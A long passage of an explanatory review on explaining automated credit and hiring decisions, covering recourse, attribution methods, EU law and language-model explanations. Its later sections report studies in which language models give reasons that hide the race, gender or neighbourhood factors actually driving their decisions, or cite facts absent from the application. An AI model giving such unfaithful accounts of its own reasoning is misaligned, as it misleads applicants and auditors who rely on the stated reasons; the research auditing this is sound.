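They argue convincingly for the narrower point that if software leaves out a factor because the applicant cannot change it, the lender should not present the software's output as the reason for the decision.

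### How often a list of reasons works as advice

If the main reasons were usually things that people could change, the dispute would matter much less. Cheon and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the features in a typical refusal letter would help the applicant get approved. Their responsiveness score for feature j is the probability that a randomly chosen change to that feature would succeed:

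μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

Here x is the applicant, f is the model and Aⱼ(x) is the set of changes the applicant could make by altering feature j alone, including any knock-on effects. Suppose a lender refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or with none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would be enough for approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0. If every feature scores 0, either the prediction is fixed or the applicant would have to change several features together.

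Cheon and colleagues used three public credit datasets: HELOC (5,842 home-equity applications), the German data (1,000 applicants) and Give Me Some Credit (120,268 borrowers). They converted most features into yes-or-no questions, such as whether monthly income is at least $5,000, so that their software could check every permitted change. They ruled out only changes that nobody could make. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model, then listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores for each refused person.

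The first three columns of figures below group refused people by what it would take to reverse the decision. The last three give the share of lists in which no feature would work by itself. All figures are percentages.

| Data and model | Fixed prediction | One feature is enough | Several features needed | LIME list fails | SHAP list fails | SHAP list fails, immutable features dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
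| HELOC, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.0 | 36.8 | 92.7 | 77.3 | 70.3 |
| HELOC, random forest | 31.3 | 31.7 | 37.0 | 86.5 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 53.1 | 25.3 | 21.6 | 93.2 | 82.3 | 79.6 |
| German, logistic regression | 7.4 | 74.2 | 18.3 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 65.1 |
| German, random forest | 28.6 | 48.0 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 89.1 | 64.6 |
| German, XGBoost | 11.8 | 68.2 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 67.3 |
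| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 72.4 | 12.0 | 65.5 | 46.8 | 33.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 0.2 | 93.2 | 6.6 | 56.5 | 26.8 | 21.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 11.5 | 76.0 | 12.5 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 30.6 |

In most of these tests, a list of the main reasons was poor advice. But the figure of 77.3% for SHAP on the HELOC data makes the method look worse than it is. With that model, 59% of refused people could not reverse the decision by changing any single feature, so any list would have failed them. Among the other 41%, SHAP listed a feature that would reverse the decision for a little over half, and LIME did so for fewer than one in five. The test also counts a list as a failure if reversing the decision requires changing two of its features together, which the applicant might well try.

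The share of refused people who got fixed predictions depended heavily on the model. On the HELOC data, it was 53.1% with XGBoost and 22.2% with logistic regression, though the two models were about equally good at telling good risks from bad on new data. A lender that chose XGBoost here would have closed off many people's routes to approval without gaining accuracy.

Dropping immutable features from the list lowered SHAP's failure rate only from 77.3% to 70.3% on the HELOC data with logistic regression. That dataset contains no protected attributes, so the dropped features were mostly records of past payment problems and an outside risk score. Dropping immutable features helped applicants more on the German data, but there they included age, sex, marital status and being a foreign worker. If a model had relied on any of these, the letter would no longer have shown it.

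Even a feature that works can mislead people if the letter doesn't give the direction or size of the change. Cheon and colleagues repeated the test on Give Me Some Credit with exact values for features such as income. Fewer than 7% of lists contained a feature that worked, kept working past some threshold and had to move in the direction most people would expect. For one applicant with a monthly income of $4,100, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a decrease of at least $581. Barocas and colleagues doubt that any real lender would be allowed to use a model like that. A lender can prevent such results by restricting the model during training.

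Cheon and colleagues recommend listing only features with a score above zero. For the HELOC logistic regression, 41% of refused people would get a list, with 2.3 features on average. This would clearly improve the advice, but the lists would no longer give the reasons for refusal. Age always scores zero, so it would never appear in the 65-year-old's letter. Cheon and colleagues reply that discrimination has separate remedies, such as audits. But an outside auditor may have only the letters to work from, and a US lender must still state the principal reasons.

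### Similar applicants, opposite advice

Nearly identical applicants can also get opposite advice. In the same test, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them if they had used less than 50.4%, or between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not at the levels in between. Suppose two other applicants differ from this one only in using 57% and 58% of their credit. The nearest approved level is just under 50.4% for the first and 65.1% for the second, so the first would get advice to pay off debt and the second to borrow more.

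Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no explanation method can avoid this problem for every model. They call a method robust if its output φ(x) varies continuously with the applicant's details x, so that tiny differences between people never cause a jump in the explanation. They call it recourse sensitive if it always points towards a profile that would satisfy the applicant, whenever one is within reach:

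φ(x) = α(y − x), for some α > 0 and some reachable y that gives the desired result

Suppose applicants can change their credit use by at most ten percentage points. Someone at 52% can get approved only by reducing it, and someone at 64% only by increasing it. Everyone between them can get approved by at least one of these changes. If the explanation changes smoothly from "reduce" to "increase", it must pass through zero somewhere in between, and the applicant at that point will get no direction even though a change could get them approved.

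The theorem states that, under mild conditions, there is always some continuous model for which no explanation method, including LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, is both robust and recourse sensitive. A method can be both for a linear points system, or for any model that approves every mixture of two approved profiles. But Fokkema and colleagues show that a simple quadratic formula is enough to make the two properties conflict, so many of the models that lenders use could have this problem.

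They would give up robustness before recourse, or offer the applicant several options at once. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a lender discriminates just from seeing it give opposite advice to a man and a woman with nearly identical files. The theorem applies only to explanations that have to work as advice. A statement of reasons does not have to point towards an approved profile, so it can vary smoothly from one applicant to the next.

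### When many people follow the advice

Following the advice may take a year or more, and the lender may have retrained its model by then. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that the advice itself can cause the new model to reject people who followed it.

Their example is a company that screens applicants for software engineering jobs. Its model has learned that good engineers often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. Rejected applicants could be told to get the degree or to publish code more often. Studying for the degree would teach them something, so later models will probably still reward it. But free tools can publish trivial changes every day. If many applicants use them, activity on GitHub will stop indicating skill, and the next model will not use it.

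König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the best possible retrained model still accepts everyone whom the original model would have accepted after they followed the advice. They prove that advice may fail this test in two ways. It may tell people to change an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, instead of a cause, such as education. Or the software may use effects to decide what to recommend to each person. The action a person took can then indicate how qualified they are, and the retrained model may count it against them.

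In experiments, ordinary counterfactual explanations often became invalid, and so did the recommendations of a causal method that looks for the easiest way to change the prediction. A method that recommends only actions likely to make the person qualified remained valid in a wide range of settings. However, using it requires knowing which inputs are causes, and a lender may not know this. It may also recommend harder changes, such as earning a degree rather than running a program that publishes code automatically.

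Barocas and colleagues report a simpler remedy from Wachter and colleagues, in which the lender promises to approve applicants who make the recommended changes, whatever its current model predicts. This would protect people's plans, which is what Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want from recourse. But lenders would have to approve some people whose changes no longer indicate that they will repay. An expiry date on the promise would limit how often this happens. Lenders that only give the reason for a refusal don't need to make such a promise, because the reason stays the same after they retrain their models.

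### Do people do better with advice or with reasons?

Upadhyay and colleagues compared the two in experiments published in 2025. Participants acted as career counsellors for students turned down for an internship. They read the refusal letter, with its explanation, and chose courses for the student to take before applying again, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The software that generated the explanations had no data on when each course would run, much as a lender has none on an applicant's family or working hours.

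The first experiment compared a counterfactual with a list of the features that had counted most. Students got accepted about equally often with either. But when the timetable made the recommended courses slow to complete, participants who had seen a counterfactual chose plans that took longer. Most of them concentrated on getting the student accepted and paid less attention to speed, while those who had seen the list more often considered both.

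Adding the size of each feature's contribution to the list did not significantly improve results. Showing two counterfactuals led to a higher acceptance rate than the list did, but the plans were still slower when the timetable was unhelpful. In every experiment, participants liked the plain list least, so a lender that asked its customers which explanation they preferred might choose the wrong one.

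These results weaken the assumption that people need precise advice to act. They are less informative about discrimination, because the participants were choosing courses, which students can take. A list with age at the top would not have helped anyone plan, since people cannot change their age. The participants were also solving a puzzle for an imaginary student, and people might use a letter about their own loan differently.

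### What the lender wants to keep secret

Barocas and colleagues trace the conflict between reasons and advice to two ideas of what respecting someone's autonomy means. The first is that people deserve to know what counted against them, whether or not they can use the information. The second is that they need to know how their choices will affect later decisions. A lender can meet the first demand by examining its own model. Meeting the second requires the lender to decide what would be good for the applicant, whose interests may differ from its own.

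Advice on how to get a loan, for example, is advice on how to get one at a particular interest rate, which the lender chooses. An applicant who wants only a cheap loan could follow the advice and qualify for an expensive one. The lender could base its advice on the rate that earns it the most. Barocas and colleagues suggest considering a legal duty to give advice in the applicant's best interests, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

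Giving people several options, or a tool for trying out changes, would leave more of the choice to them. But each answer reveals a little more about the model. With enough answers, a competitor could copy it, and applicants could learn to manipulate it. Lenders therefore have a reason to keep explanations short.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents a method meant to give accurate explanations that reveal as little as possible about the model. It applies to models made up of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. If one rule refuses everybody with an income below $5,000, quoting it would reveal how the model treats that whole group. The method instead adds other facts about the applicant, chosen so that the explanation fits as few other people as possible. The lender might tell an applicant that it refused them because their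 income is below $5,000 and they are 20 or younger.

Zhong and colleagues call this explanation faithful because the model refuses everyone who fits it. LIME did worse by that standard. On one credit dataset, 20% of the people the model would approve also fit LIME's conditions. Zhong and colleagues then simulated attackers who sent 2,000 invented applications and used the answers to train a copy of the model. On two of three credit datasets, copies trained with the padded explanations were usually less accurate than copies trained with the quoted rule, and sometimes the attackers learned hardly more than they would have without explanations.

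The secrecy harms the people who receive the letters. In the example, the model never considered age. A 20-year-old might complain of age discrimination that did not happen, or wait until 21 to apply again and get the same result. If a different rule did use age, the applicant could not tell that condition from the padding. Zhong and colleagues suggest that people could use these explanations to appeal, take legal action or improve their position, but for any of these they would need to know which conditions the model had used. A US lender would also have trouble reconciling such a letter with its duty to accurately describe the factors it considered.

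### The right to an explanation in EU law

The EU's highest court dealt with the secrecy problem differently. In Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The customer asked the credit agency how it had reached its assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

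The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

That remark supports counterfactual explanations but does not clearly support recourse explanations. The Court did not limit the different data to things a person can change, so a different age would count. It also connected the right to people's ability to challenge the decision, which is the second of Wachter and colleagues' aims. An agency that left out age because nobody can change it would struggle to argue that it had explained the principles it applied.

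The Court also held that a company cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This seems better than padding, because someone independent sees the real rule and the applicant does not receive a misleading one.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right, which covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring and hiring. A person who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation does not have to advise the person on what to do. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions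 in which a human played a real part. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

Under the act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the date for Article 86 unchanged but would postpone the provision that defines which systems are high-risk. If that provision is postponed, a lender could argue that the right in Article 86 does not yet apply to any system.

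### Giving reasons and advice separately

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that every decision should come with an explanation of the reasons, and that lenders may also give advice if they label it as a recommendation. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien had already argued that finding good advice is more like recommending films or products than explaining a model, because it means choosing a few suitable options from many.

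A notice for the 65-year-old could have two parts.

| Part of the notice | Inputs it may mention | What this applicant would read |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Everything the model used, including immutable features | Your age counted most against you |
| Advice | Only what the applicant can change and should have to change | You would have got the loan with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income |

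The main advantage of separating reasons from advice is that the lender can use a suitable method for each, and an auditor can check each by a suitable standard. The reasons should match what the model did and state the comparison group. The advice should work when the auditor enters the new profile into the model. A single list has to meet both standards, and in the results on the HELOC data it rarely does.

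The two parts will sometimes seem to contradict each other. In the earlier example, where a lender gives members of a favoured group two extra points, the rejected applicant's income counted in their favour, yet the advice was to earn $20,000 more. The notice would have to explain that extra income could make up for a disadvantage elsewhere. This might confuse some readers, but it would show them that their income had not counted against them.

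US law already requires lenders to print the first line of that table whenever age is a principal reason, though they would resist because it makes a lawsuit more likely. The more serious limitation is that separate reasons do not reveal proxies, so somebody still has to compare the decisions for different groups.

People may also read the advice and ignore the reasons. Participants in Upadhyay and colleagues' study preferred counterfactuals to plain lists, and followed the counterfactuals even when a faster plan was available. The experiments compared the formats but did not combine them, so they do not show what people would do with both. Until someone tests this, it makes sense to put the reasons first. The lender should also give a date until which it will honour the advice.

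The two parts matter most for applicants with a fixed prediction. Cheon and colleagues propose withholding the usual explanation from them. The lender could instead give the reasons in full and state in the advice section that no change open to the applicant would reverse the decision. Applicants who cannot improve their chances most need to know whether the obstacle was an old default or their age.

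## Explanations written by language models

A lender that gives reasons and advice separately must still put both in words applicants can understand. Companies increasingly leave the writing to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In some systems, the language model only explains a decision made by another model or a set of rules, so an auditor can compare the explanation with the scores or rules that produced the decision. In others, the language model reads the application, makes the decision and gives its own reasons. The auditor then has no separate record to compare and has to test the explanation by changing the application.

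### Putting attribution scores into words

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) examined texts that explain SHAP scores to the people the predictions are about. They trained prediction models on German credit data, a survey of Saudi employees, Portuguese school records and US law school records, leaving out the protected attributes. For each dataset, they took 100 people with unfavourable predictions and had five language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B) explain the results in at most 250 words.

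Each prompt contained the person's details, the three inputs with the largest SHAP scores, and a statement that the prediction model had not used the protected attributes. The researchers ran three versions of each prompt: one with the person's true protected attributes, one without them, and one with one of them changed. They measured how accurately each explanation described the three inputs, which other inputs it mentioned, and how positive its wording was.

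The texts rarely mentioned protected attributes. Depending on the language model, the average text mentioned between 1.1% and 6.8% of the protected attributes in its dataset. Outside the school data, 45 of the 46 mentions were assurances that the prediction model had not used the attribute.

The language model had no access to the prediction model and was repeating a statement from the prompt, so its assurances are not evidence about the prediction model. It would probably have written the same sentence if the statement had been false. In the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave the assurance to 38% of non-white applicants but only 12% of white ones, although it was equally true for everyone. Even when the assurance is true, it rules out only the direct use of a protected attribute, not the use of proxies for it.

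The explanations for the school data contained the opposite error. GPT-4o mini mentioned health for 28% of students in poor health and 2% of those in good health, although the model it was explaining had no health data. In nearly half of these mentions, it wrote that health affected the result. An auditor who trusted these explanations would have suspected the explained model of disability discrimination.

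Swapping an attribute shows which differences come from the label itself.

| Language model | Measure | True attribute in the prompt | Swapped attribute in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Assurances about race, for non-white law school applicants | 38% | 10% (as white) |
| GPT-4o mini | Mentions of health, for students in good health | 2% | 44% (as in bad health) |
| GPT-4.1 | Positive wording for girls, from −1 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 (as boys) |
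| GPT-4o mini | Most important input described in the right direction, for employees aged 21 to 30 | 34% | 32% (as older) |

The label causes the differences in the first three rows, and leaving it out of the prompt mostly removes them. Leaving it out can also make room for more explanation. Texts for non-white law school applicants mentioned 28% of the inputs outside the top three when the prompt left out the protected attributes and 15% when it included them, partly because the assurances took up some of the 250 words.

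The result in the last row has a different cause. In the Saudi data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, probably because short experience sounds like a weakness. About half of the women had that much experience, compared with a quarter of the men. As a result, GPT-4o mini correctly stated whether the most important input helped or hurt for 37% of women and 70% of men. Leaving out sex does not correct such errors, and it sometimes added others. Without the protected attributes, GPT-4o mini stated 84% of values correctly for women, down from 96%.

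Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the two most expensive models, showed no significant accuracy gaps between groups. With these models, leaving out the protected attributes removed every other significant difference between groups. But the researchers corrected for multiple tests separately in hundreds of small batches, so chance probably produced some of the study's 59 significant differences. The large effects of swapping a label are more credible, because they come from comparing two texts about the same person.

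A company can catch many of these errors by checking each text against the SHAP scores before sending it. Even an accurate text has all the limitations of the scores, including that they don't show what a proxy stands for.

### When a correct reason leaves the request denied

An explanation can also be accurate but useless as advice. Arunkumar (2026) tested this in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* with seven sets of rules for which a program can work out every reason for a denial. Four control access to documents, code and computer systems. The other three are US eligibility rules for food assistance (SNAP), federal student aid and public housing.

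In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a denial. A language model correctly explained that the family's assets were too high. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, the agency will deny the application because of the home.

In general, acting on an explanation can reverse a denial only if it cites at least one fact from every reason that applies. In six of the seven systems, when two or more reasons applied, acting on one correct reason left the request denied in 96% to 100% of cases. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, so changing that fact was always enough.

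Arunkumar then scored 141,750 explanations by 20 language models. A separate language model listed the facts each explanation gave as reasons, and a program checked whether any change to those facts could reverse the decision while the request stayed the same. Arunkumar also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same verdict in 95% of cases.

When a denial had several reasons, the smaller open models passed this test 23% to 70% of the time, while the most advanced models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 92% to 99% of the time. When four or more reasons applied, the advanced models' average pass rate fell to 84%. Instructing the models to name every rule that caused the denial raised pass rates by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had passed less than 90% of the time.

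The test is generous, because an explanation passes if some change to the cited facts would work, even if the text doesn't identify that change. In a further test, 13 models wrote explanations addressed to the applicant, and the program made exactly the changes recommended. These changes led to approval for only 8% to 56% of the explanations, depending on the model.

For denials with several stated reasons, checking whether the reasons were true was no better than guessing at predicting which explanations could lead to approval. An auditor therefore has to test separately whether the advice works.

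Under the benefit rules, many applicants could not reverse the decision at all.

| Benefit | Share of denials with several reasons that the applicant cannot reverse | Facts that the study treats as immutable |
|---|---|---|
| Food assistance | 45% | Being elderly or disabled; citizenship or eligible immigration status |
| Student aid | 70% | Already having a bachelor's degree; citizenship or eligible immigration status |
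| Public housing | 86% | A conviction for producing methamphetamine; lifetime registration as a sex offender; immigration status |

These percentages count every possible combination of facts once, so they don't estimate how many real applicants are in this position. They are also not evidence of unlawful discrimination, since the agencies are applying published rules. But the explanations can mislead in the same way as a recourse explanation that leaves out age. Suppose a housing applicant has too many assets and an immigration status that rules out admission. An explanation that mentions only the assets gives a true reason and something the applicant could change, but omits the status that would still rule out admission. Arunkumar did not measure how often language models tell such people that no change would help.

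The problem is probably smaller in lending models that add up points, because a higher income can make up for a short job history. It would return if the lender also had absolute rules, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy.

### When the language model makes the decision

Several experiments have had language models make decisions about applications, changing demographic details and checking whether the models' written reasoning mentions them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide which job candidates to interview. They changed details that signal race or gender, such as the name, on real résumés, and included a warning against bias in every prompt.

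With simple prompts, the models treated the versions about equally. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks searched the justifications of three commercial models that showed significant gaps and found no mention of race or gender. They also found no acknowledgment of either in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about 63 résumés, even though changing the demographic signal had reversed the decision on each one.

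Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test. Their software proposes factors that might influence a decision, writes versions of each application with and without the factor, and counts the reversed decisions. It reports a factor if its effect is statistically significant and the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of the reversed cases.

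Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), unstated factors including gender, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency and the formality of the writing changed approval rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants with a minority religion, but religion was cited in its reasoning in only 12% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and acceptable in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

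The models sometimes cite such factors in their reasoning, and the software rejected many of the factors it proposed for this reason. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But the researchers count a disclaimer as a mention, including Grok's remark in loan decisions that an applicant's background was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model that mentions race more often is therefore not necessarily more accurate about its influence.

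Other research finds that a model's explanation is a poor guide to what influenced its decision. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) compared the influences implied by models' explanations with the factors that changed their answers, and found that some explanations hid social bias. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured bias in models' reasoning and in their answers. The correlation was below 0.6 in most cases, so bias in the reasoning usually accounted for less than 36% of the variation in the bias of the answers.

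### Which group the models favour

The direction of the effect differs between experiments. All the unstated effects of gender and race that Arcuschin and colleagues counted favoured women or minority applicants.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched versions of 2,484 résumés. The models estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. The written recommendations for women used warmer adjectives and fewer words suggesting drive or leadership than those for men.

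Most of this difference in wording came from the résumés themselves, because the researchers had described women with words like "empathetic" and men with words like "decisive". When both versions used the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but the wording of the recommendations rarely changed significantly. An auditor who read only the recommendations would probably have missed the effect of gender on salary.

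Giving women higher interview rates because of their sex directly uses a protected attribute, just as favouring men would. An auditor therefore has to test for effects in both directions.

### Equal decisions with unequal reasons

A model's explanations can sometimes reveal a difference that its decisions do not. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications, each in two versions. The applicant's finances were the same in both, but one version gave the income level and minority share of the original neighbourhood, and the other gave those of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income. Each model had to approve or deny the loan and choose reasons for any denial from nine standard codes.

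Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B and mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The fourth model, Mistral 7B, had an average gap of only 0.6 points. But when it denied both versions of a New York application, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for the Hispanic-neighbourhood version and 2.6 for the white-neighbourhood one. It chose "Other" for 51% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood denials and 8% of the white-neighbourhood ones.

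None of the nine codes refers to the make-up of the neighbourhood, so the models could report its influence only under "Other". Some of the reasons they gave had no basis in the application. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history for 53% of denials in Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 46% in the matching white neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history.

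Instructing the models to avoid discrimination did not reliably help. Across 60 combinations of model, state and minority group, the models chose "Other" significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 combinations without the instruction and in 35 with it. Refused applicants can do very little with "Other", and it probably would not meet Regulation B's requirement for specific reasons.

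These gaps may be a different size in real lending. The prompts stated the minority share of the neighbourhood, which a lender would have good reason to leave out, and contained no credit score, so the models had little other information to use. The models were also much smaller than those a lender would probably use. Even so, the Mistral result is a good reason to compare explanations as well as decisions.

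### Reading the text or changing the inputs

Auditors learn more from changing a model's inputs than from reading its explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning gave no sign that race or gender mattered for any of the 63 résumés, yet changing the demographic signal reversed the decision on all of them. Explanations can also point to influences that don't exist, as in the school data. An auditor can treat a mention of race or health as a lead to test, but learns very little from its absence.

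The researchers found even the Mistral difference only because they had changed the neighbourhood. A single letter that gives "Other" as the reason could be about any applicant. Explanations are much better evidence when the auditor can compare them across matched applications.

Asking for reasons can change the decisions. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, having the models reason before answering removed the gap that the company description had caused, but an instruction to be highly selective brought the gap back. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés that had no names but still contained clues such as languages and hobbies, and found that asking for explanations may amplify bias. An auditor should therefore use the company's own prompt without adding a request for reasons.

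Changing the inputs is less precise here than in an ordinary credit model, where the auditor can flip a single entry for sex. A résumé often has no such entry, so the auditor changes a name or a college, which may also suggest social class. Karvonen and Marks tried to separate race from these other signals by altering the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They used a different set of texts to find the direction in which activations differ between Black and white people, then removed that difference from every activation v:

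v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u is the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The researchers did the same for gender. In four open models, the gaps usually fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. This is good evidence that race and gender caused most of the gaps in those models, but they could not run the test on the commercial models whose justifications they had searched.

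A test that finds no gap is also limited evidence of fairness. The models that passed Karvonen and Marks's simple tests failed when the prompts were realistic. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found no significant difference in mortgage approvals between applicants with typically Black and typically white names, yet reports bias inside the model. The auditor can conclude only that the changes made no difference in the prompts tested, and should repeat the test whenever the company changes its prompt or model.

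Under Regulation B, a lender's refusal letters may cite only factors it actually scored, and a lender that lets a language model decide has difficulty identifying those factors. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that without faithful reasons, a lender could give an innocuous reason for a refusal that was really based on a protected attribute. A lender that copies the language model's account into the letter could do this without knowing it. To find out whether a stated reason mattered, the lender would have to change that fact in the application and see whether the decision changes.

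## How people judge fairness from explanations

Only someone who can query a model can test a stated reason by changing the inputs. Applicants usually have to judge from the explanation alone, and so do the loan officers and recruiters who receive a model's advice.

Experiments on how well people judge fairness from explanations measure both perceived fairness, which is how fair people say a model is, and detection, which is whether they rate a discriminating model lower than one that doesn't discriminate. An explanation that makes every model look fairer raises perceived fairness without helping anyone detect discrimination. Some experiments also record people's final decisions, because a person can notice discrimination and still follow the model.

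### When the explanation names race

In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues asked 160 online workers in the United States to rate the fairness of a model's predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. For half of the workers, the model was trained on raw data from Broward County, Florida, and being Black raised a defendant's predicted risk. For the other half, it was trained on corrected data, and race had almost no effect. Each person rated six predictions from 1 to 7. Two of the six were borderline cases in which changing the defendant's race would have reversed the raw-data model's prediction.

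Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. Two described the model as a whole, by listing the weight of each input or by giving reoffending rates for each category of defendant. The other two explained the individual case, by reporting what had happened to similar defendants or by giving a counterfactual explanation limited to single changes.

Participants rated the raw-data model as less fair than the corrected one, and the borderline cases as less fair than the others. Explanations of the individual case made the borderline cases stand out more. The counterfactual seemed to work best on the raw-data model, since it stated that a white defendant would have had a different result. That last finding was not significant (p = 0.66) until the researchers accounted for people's existing opinions about using race (p = 0.03).

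A third of the participants considered it fair or neutral to use race, and they did not rate the raw-data model lower. A person therefore has to both notice that the model uses race and object to it before giving a low rating, so ratings can understate how many people noticed.

Everyone in this experiment saw an explanation, so it can't show whether seeing one is better than seeing none. The models always had race as an input, and participants rated predictions instead of making the final decisions. Later experiments included groups that saw no explanation, tested proxies and recorded decisions, and their results were less encouraging.

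### Gender and a proxy for gender

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 350 people in the United States predict whether applicants would repay small loans on time. The researchers took real loans from the lending website Prosper and added either the applicant's gender or a university. Some of the universities were women's colleges, which made university a proxy for gender. The researchers assigned genders so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time, then trained models on this data. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay.

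Some participants also saw a feature attribution as a bar chart. After ten applicants, everyone read that the model had failed the four-fifths test. Some participants in the proxy groups also learned which colleges were mostly for women, while the others read only a general warning about proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

| What changed | Noticing unfairness: gender / proxy | Women's approval rate relative to men's: gender / proxy |
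|---|---|---|
| Explanation added | Rose / no clear change | Fell / fell |
| Told of the bias, no explanation | No clear change / no clear change | No clear change / no clear change |
| Told of the bias and the proxy's link to gender, no explanation | Not tested / rose | Not tested / no clear change |
| Told of the bias, with explanation | No clear change / rose | No clear change / rose |
| Told of the bias and the proxy's link to gender, with explanation | Not tested / rose | Not tested / rose |

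On their own, explanations helped people detect direct use of gender but not use of the proxy. In both cases, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who did not. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of challenging it, and some comments fit this account. When the chart showed a women's college counting against an applicant, one participant wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". Participants without charts relied on their own views of the colleges.

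Explanations also made people's predictions more accurate when measured against the repayment records. The researchers had built the gender gap into those records, so agreeing with the model's bias counted as accuracy, and the improvement does not justify the lower approval rate for women. Agreeing with a biased model could also count as accuracy at a lender whose records reflect past discrimination.

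The results for people who learned about the women's colleges are the best evidence here that explanations can help. Without a chart, these people noticed the unfairness but did not make fairer decisions. With a chart, they could see which predictions the college had affected, and they approved more women relative to men.

However, this improvement only made up for the harm the explanations had done, since people with both the chart and the extra information approved women and men no more equally than people with neither. The message about bias also told participants that decision-makers should follow the four-fifths rule, and no group judged the second ten applicants without a message. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from obeying the rule or from practice.

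### The same recommendations with different words highlighted

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) recruited 600 members of the public to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. All participants received an AI recommendation for each biography, but one group got no explanation. For the other two groups, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the model's recommendation. A second group saw job-related words highlighted, such as "research", and a third saw words associated with gender, such as "husband".

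The highlighted words came from two different models, but the researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same recommendation. Every wrong recommendation matched a gender stereotype, either labeling a female professor a teacher or a male teacher a professor.

People who saw job-related words highlighted rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and people who saw gendered words highlighted rated it at 2.54. The recommendations were identical, so the highlighted words must have caused the difference. One of the three rating questions asked whether it was fair to use those words, which probably made the difference larger.

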